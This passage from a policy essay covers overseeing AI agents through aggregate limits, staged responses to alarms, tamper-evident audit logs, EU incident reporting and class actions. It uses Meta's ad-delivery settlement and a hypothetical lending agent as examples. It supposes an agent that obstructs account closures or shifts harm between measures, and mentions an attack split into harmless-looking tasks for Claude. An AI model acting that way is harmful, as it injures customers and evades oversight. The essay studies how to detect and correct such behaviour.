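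| Share of advertisements that may exceed the limit | Impressions exempt if Meta picks at random | Impressions exempt if Meta picks the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (the 10% limit for race) | 19% | 78.9% |
| 39% (the 5% limit for race) | 39% | 90.3% |

A target of 81% could therefore protect as little as 21% of impressions. The researchers recommend setting separate targets for advertisements of different sizes and having the reviewer check which ones exceed the limit.

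**Meta can meet the limit by reducing everyone's access.** Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) makes the same criticism, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down. Suppose an advertisement reaches 600 women and 400 men, once each, and the eligible ratio is 50/50. Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing the advertisement to 200 fewer women, without showing it to any more men. The hair-product results suggest that something like this happened. Imana and colleagues propose requiring that VRS not reduce the total number of impressions.

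### Splitting the budget

The researchers also tried a much simpler method. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under VRS. They ran this comparison 36 times, with the same six advertisements.

In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black people, white people, men and women, and each person cost less to reach. So the extra cost of VRS comes from Meta's design, and balance doesn't require it. Splitting the budget is also easier to explain to an advertiser, who currently can't find out how VRS changed their bids or what that cost them.

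An equal budget doesn't guarantee equal impressions, however, because some groups cost more to reach, and the researchers present the method as a starting point. Most advertisers also don't know the race of the people they target, so Meta would have to divide the audience for them. That may conflict with the settlement, which bars Meta from offering housing advertisers any targeting option that relates directly to race or sex. A campaign aimed only at white men seems to use such an option, even if three matching campaigns run alongside it. A court might accept the arrangement if Meta ran it automatically and every group got a share, but nobody seems to have tested this.

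### After June 2026

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced what happened then, and it is unclear whether Meta still uses VRS. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. At three reports a year, there should have been four or five more by June 2026, but the department last updated the page in January 2025, so their absence from it may mean little.

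Meta's advertising policies still contained a rule on labelling special categories of advertisement in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks company policies. But an advertisement's label doesn't show how Meta's software uses it. An outsider could check by repeating the paired campaigns. A return to a 60–65% Black audience for the hair-product advertisement would suggest that Meta had switched VRS off.

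### From advertisements to agents

The case shows that a company can hold a live system to a limit on its aggregate behaviour, even when the system makes each decision in a fraction of a second. The three gaps would matter for AI agents too. If the lender had to offer hardship plans equally to groups A and B, it could make repeated offers to the same few people in group B, meet the target for its small loan products but not its largest, or offer fewer plans to group A. A better limit would count customers rather than offers, weight each product by its number of customers, and set a minimum for the total number of plans.

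But Meta's problem was easier than the lender's, partly because VRS had to control only one measure, the make-up of an audience. The lender's agent sends reminders, offers plans and closes accounts, so pressure to improve one measure can move the harm to another. For instance, it could close the gap in offers but give group B shorter plans.

The settlement also named the groups in advance. Obstruction may fall mostly on people who are tired, busy or easily discouraged. Nobody has defined that group, and no census table gives its share of the lender's customers, so a monitor can't calculate an eligible ratio for it.

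Volume also matters. A $20 advertisement got about 1,500 impressions in a day, so VRS could measure and correct the skew while the campaign was still running. With 200 customers falling behind each month, the lender would need seven and a half months to make 1,500 decisions about hardship plans. Impressions are also interchangeable, so Meta can make up for a skewed morning in the afternoon, but offering someone else a hardship plan in December doesn't help a borrower who needed one in June.

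The lender also has nothing quite like a bid. It could change the agent's instructions, but a prompt gives far less precise control than a multiplier.

Finally, anyone can buy an advertisement, so Imana and colleagues could test VRS without needing permission to see Meta's internal data. They used 72 advertisements at $20 each, or $1,440 at most. To test the lender's agent the same way, an outsider would need hundreds of borrowers who had fallen behind on real loans. The lender or its regulator would therefore have to let testers submit invented cases to the live agent. Meta's reviewer never did this with test advertisements.

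## What should happen when a trigger fires?

An alarm is a reason to investigate an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent has harmed anyone. When harm is rare, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms may be real, and even a real gap can have an innocent explanation. But if the lender waits for proof before acting, more customers will give up on closing their accounts. It makes sense to respond in stages, starting with the steps that do the least damage if the alarm is false.

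### Five responses

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Sample cases for human review | One alarm | Staff read 50 closure conversations |
| Ask the operator to justify the pattern | An alarm that the sample doesn't explain | The lender has two weeks to say why closures take six exchanges |
| Slow or narrow the agent | No adequate reason so far, and harm that grows during the investigation | The agent may ask only two questions per closure |
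| Stop the agent | Strong evidence, or weaker evidence if nobody could undo the harm | The agent stops starting repossessions |
| Compensate people | A finding that the pattern was unjustified | The lender refunds fees |

Reviewing a random sample of cases works well for some problems. If the agent gives a false reason in a tenth of cases, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%). But a reviewer who reads 50 polite, permitted messages and finds nothing wrong has only repeated the per-action check. The sample should therefore also include comparable cases from outside the pattern, such as those of customers whose accounts the agent closed quickly.

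Acting before the investigation ends is worthwhile on average when pH > C, or p > C/H, where p is the chance that the pattern is harmful, H is the harm that acting now would prevent in that case, and C is the loss that acting would cause.

Suppose that, if the agent is keeping customers from closing their accounts, they would lose $20,000 during a two-week investigation. Limiting the agent to two questions would cost $2,000, which is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 10%. Stopping the agent completely would cost $60,000, partly because borrowers would wait longer for hardship plans, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the harm were certain. But if the agent might be wrongly repossessing homes and could do $600,000 of damage in two weeks, stopping it would be worthwhile if the chance of harm were above 10%. Harm that the lender can undo should count for less in this calculation. A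 refund makes up for most of the damage from a fee, but a family may never get back a home that someone else has bought.

Singapore's IMDA, a government agency for digital technology, takes a similar approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, as well as unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. According to a summary by the company LatticeFlow AI, the framework's responses to monitoring range from scheduling a review to halting the agent. IMDA also prefers hard limits to instructions. If the lender is restricting its agent by telling it to ask fewer questions, the agent may still ask too many. Software that closes the account after the second answer would prevent this.

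### Who has to explain the pattern

US courts use a method called burden-shifting in discrimination cases, and it suits agents well:

1. The pattern creates a presumption that something is wrong, as the eighth call in a week does for a debt collector.
2. The operator offers a reason, and a reviewer tests it against the records.
3. If the reason holds up, the reviewer asks whether a less harmful way would have served the same purpose.

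This presumption is fair because a customer sees only one conversation, while the lender has all the records and can rerun its agent. At first it only requires the lender to answer, which an honest lender should usually be able to do. This addresses the obvious complaint that the presumption treats a company as guilty because of a statistic.

Suppose the agent normally sends 500 of 10,000 requests a month to manual review, and an alarm sounds when it sends 800. The lender explains that thieves stole the passwords of 4,000 customers. The reviewer finds that those customers account for 310 of the 800 reviews, which leaves 490 for everyone else, about the usual number. The agent also sent transfers out of their accounts to review, which the lender gains nothing by delaying. A code sent by text message would have been quicker than a review, but the thieves had changed the phone numbers on some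 accounts. The lender had a good reason and no better option, so the reviewer closes the case.

A second trigger fires because closing an account typically takes six exchanges. The lender says the agent's questions prevent fraud, but the agent asks only two when a customer sends money to a new payee. The lender then says, correctly, that some customers want to hear about a better rate, so the reviewer looks for a less harmful way to tell them. The lender tries its shorter closure process with an optional link to other rates, and far more customers finish closing their accounts, with no rise in fraud. The presumption stands, and the lender has to drop the extra questions and compensate people.

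In both cases the reviewer checked the lender's reason by working out what else would be true if it were correct. This protects against explanations invented afterwards, which a language model can produce in any quantity.

The third step is harder for outsiders. In US discrimination cases, the person complaining normally has to identify the less harmful alternative, but only the lender can easily test other versions of its agent. A rule for agents should therefore probably let the reviewer order such tests.

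### Records for checking the agent's actions

The reviewer can test a reason only if the lender kept the right records before the alarm. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) sets out five conditions for a defensible audit. The last column shows how they apply to the lender.

| Condition | Question | What the lender should record |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The full text of each question, and not only that the agent sent a message |
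| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers to staff |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | Every fact that a rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The agent's version, its instructions and who approved them |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Proof that nobody has changed the log |

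On the third condition, Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the log can't show whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries it contains. For example, a log that stores the agent's messages but not the customers' replies can't show whether the agent kept offering insurance to people who had refused it.

They rank evidence integrity from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, someone can change entries without detection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. At level 3, digital signatures let outsiders verify the entries. The lender has a motive to alter its log during an investigation, and if it holds the signing key, it could rewrite the whole chain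 and sign it again. It could rule this out by sending the latest hash to an outside body every day.

This kind of logging hardly slows an agent down. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, software that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, linked records. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a typical model response takes 1 to 30 seconds. But the records were more reliable for identifying which agent had acted than for tracing the chain of people and agents that had delegated the task to it.

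Reconstructing missing records afterwards is much less reliable than keeping them in the first place. One method hides statistical signals in agents' text so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which part. When the researchers removed all agent names, its attributions were correct only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the other methods they tested.

### Records for checking a campaign

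Nian and colleagues define auditability for a single execution of an agent, so reviewing a whole campaign requires three more kinds of record. The first is data on which group each customer belongs to. Nian and colleagues' result about missing fields applies here too, because without this data in the log, reviewers can't tell whether the gap in hardship plans between groups is within the limit.

A reviewer also needs to know what the agent didn't do, because a list of offers leaves out the customers who never got one. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their measure of lifecycle coverage, which can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest marking when each phase begins and ends. As with closure requests, the lender could open an entry when a customer becomes eligible for a plan and close it when the agent offers the plan, refuses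 it or lets the opportunity pass.

Finally, the reviewer needs to know what happened to customers. The lender can record whether an account closed or a plan succeeded, but it would have to ask a random sample of borrowers to learn whether they skipped rent.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. An agent that assesses whether borrowers can afford a hardship plan might therefore be high-risk, but one that only sends reminders or closes accounts probably isn't.

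The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must monitor it after release and report serious incidents to a national authority. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), providers normally have up to 15 days to report after they become aware of an incident, or 10 if someone dies. They have 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that also breaks EU law across several member states. A company that uses the system should inform the provider and the authority within 24 hours. An alarm alone probably doesn't start the reporting period, because the system has to be at least a likely cause of the harm. An unexplained pattern might.

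The provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. The European Commission includes software updates, changed settings and edited logs among such changes. In the staged responses above, the lender should therefore save a copy of the agent's old version, instructions and memory before narrowing the agent, and help the provider tell the authorities about the change.

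In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft guidance assumes that an incident is a single occurrence involving a single system. One of their examples is a cyberattack in which someone split the work into innocuous-looking tasks for Claude. They argue that the attack would not clearly be reportable, because the harm came from the tasks combined. They also want a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents.

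The Commission wants reports to reveal "potentially harmful patterns", and it makes breaches of fundamental rights reportable only when they happen on a large scale. One of its examples is a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects loan applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. An unjustified gap in hardship plans could therefore be reportable.

The Commission's draft fits pressure and obstruction badly, even when only one agent is involved. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, but the lender's agent may have asked six questions since its first day. It counts harm to property as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, a test poorly suited to a few months of unwanted fees. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

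The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The articles on monitoring and incidents still apply from 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so it is doubtful that the lender's provider has to report anything before December 2027. Even then, a private company's existing agent stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

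The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template. It could use the template to recommend tracking rates and gaps as well as single failures.

The amendment gives the EU's AI Office its own procedure for some systems, including those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. If the office has reasonable grounds for suspicion, it can open an investigation and order the company to explain its system and keep relevant data. The company can offer commitments, which the office can make binding. Otherwise, the office must share its preliminary findings before it rules against the company, orders changes or imposes fines. A lender that builds its agent on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority instead.

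### Class actions

A fine does not compensate the lender's customers, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $120 in fees. A class action combines many similar claims into one case, which can make small claims worth bringing.

AI agents make class actions easier because a single agent follows one set of instructions, which a court can examine once for everyone, while a hundred human collectors each have their own habits. But the agent also has a different conversation with each customer, which makes class actions harder because the lender can argue that the customers' claims have too little in common. Lawmakers can reduce this difficulty by making the agent's developer liable, or by banning the use of a discriminatory agent whether or not a customer can prove a loss. The first option could make a developer pay for a lender's misuse, and the second could punish a lender whose agent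 hurt nobody.

A class action can also deal with harm that is provable only for a group. Suppose the agent offers plans to 240 of 1,000 people in group B, when fair treatment would have meant 300 offers. Sixty of the 760 people without a plan should have had one, but nobody knows which 60. Each of the 760 has about an 8% chance of being one of them, far below the usual standard of "more likely than not", so all of them could lose if they sued separately. In a class action, a court could calculate the loss for the whole group. If a plan is worth $500, the total is $30,000, or about $39 for each of the 760.

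Closures produce the opposite error. If the extra questions stopped about 330 of the 410 customers who didn't finish, each of the 410 has about an 80% chance of having lost out because of the questions. All 410 could win separate cases, and the lender would then compensate about 80 people it didn't harm.

Paying every borrower the average loss is still crude. The 60 people who missed out on a plan would get $39 instead of $500, and 700 others would get money they weren't owed. US courts have often been reluctant to rely on statistics in this way. For borrowers who are still behind, it would be better to make the lender reassess all 760 files with a corrected agent and offer plans to those who qualify.

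### Small lenders and sensitive data

A lender with 200 late borrowers would struggle to do all this. It has few staff to investigate alarms and too few cases to detect most gaps between groups. To look for those gaps, it might have to hold data on race or religion that its customers would rather it didn't have.

Even a small company can manage some of this work, since counting reminders and timing closures requires no sensitive data and little statistics. If many lenders use the same agent, its provider could combine their results, although this might hide a problem caused by one lender's instructions. The European Parliament and Council also allow smaller providers to use simpler technical documentation and to match their quality management to their size, but they must still ensure the required level of protection. The cost of staff time is still a fair objection, since the 8.3 milliseconds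 measured for Aegis doesn't include the time people spend reading the logs.

The amendment lets both providers and the companies that use their systems process sensitive data, such as race, religion or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected.

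These safeguards answer much of the privacy objection, but they can make a remedy harder. An outside reviewer may not be able to repeat the lender's calculation without access to the group data. The lender should also identify the people it owes before it deletes the data, because it may not be able to do so once it has fixed its agent and the data is gone.
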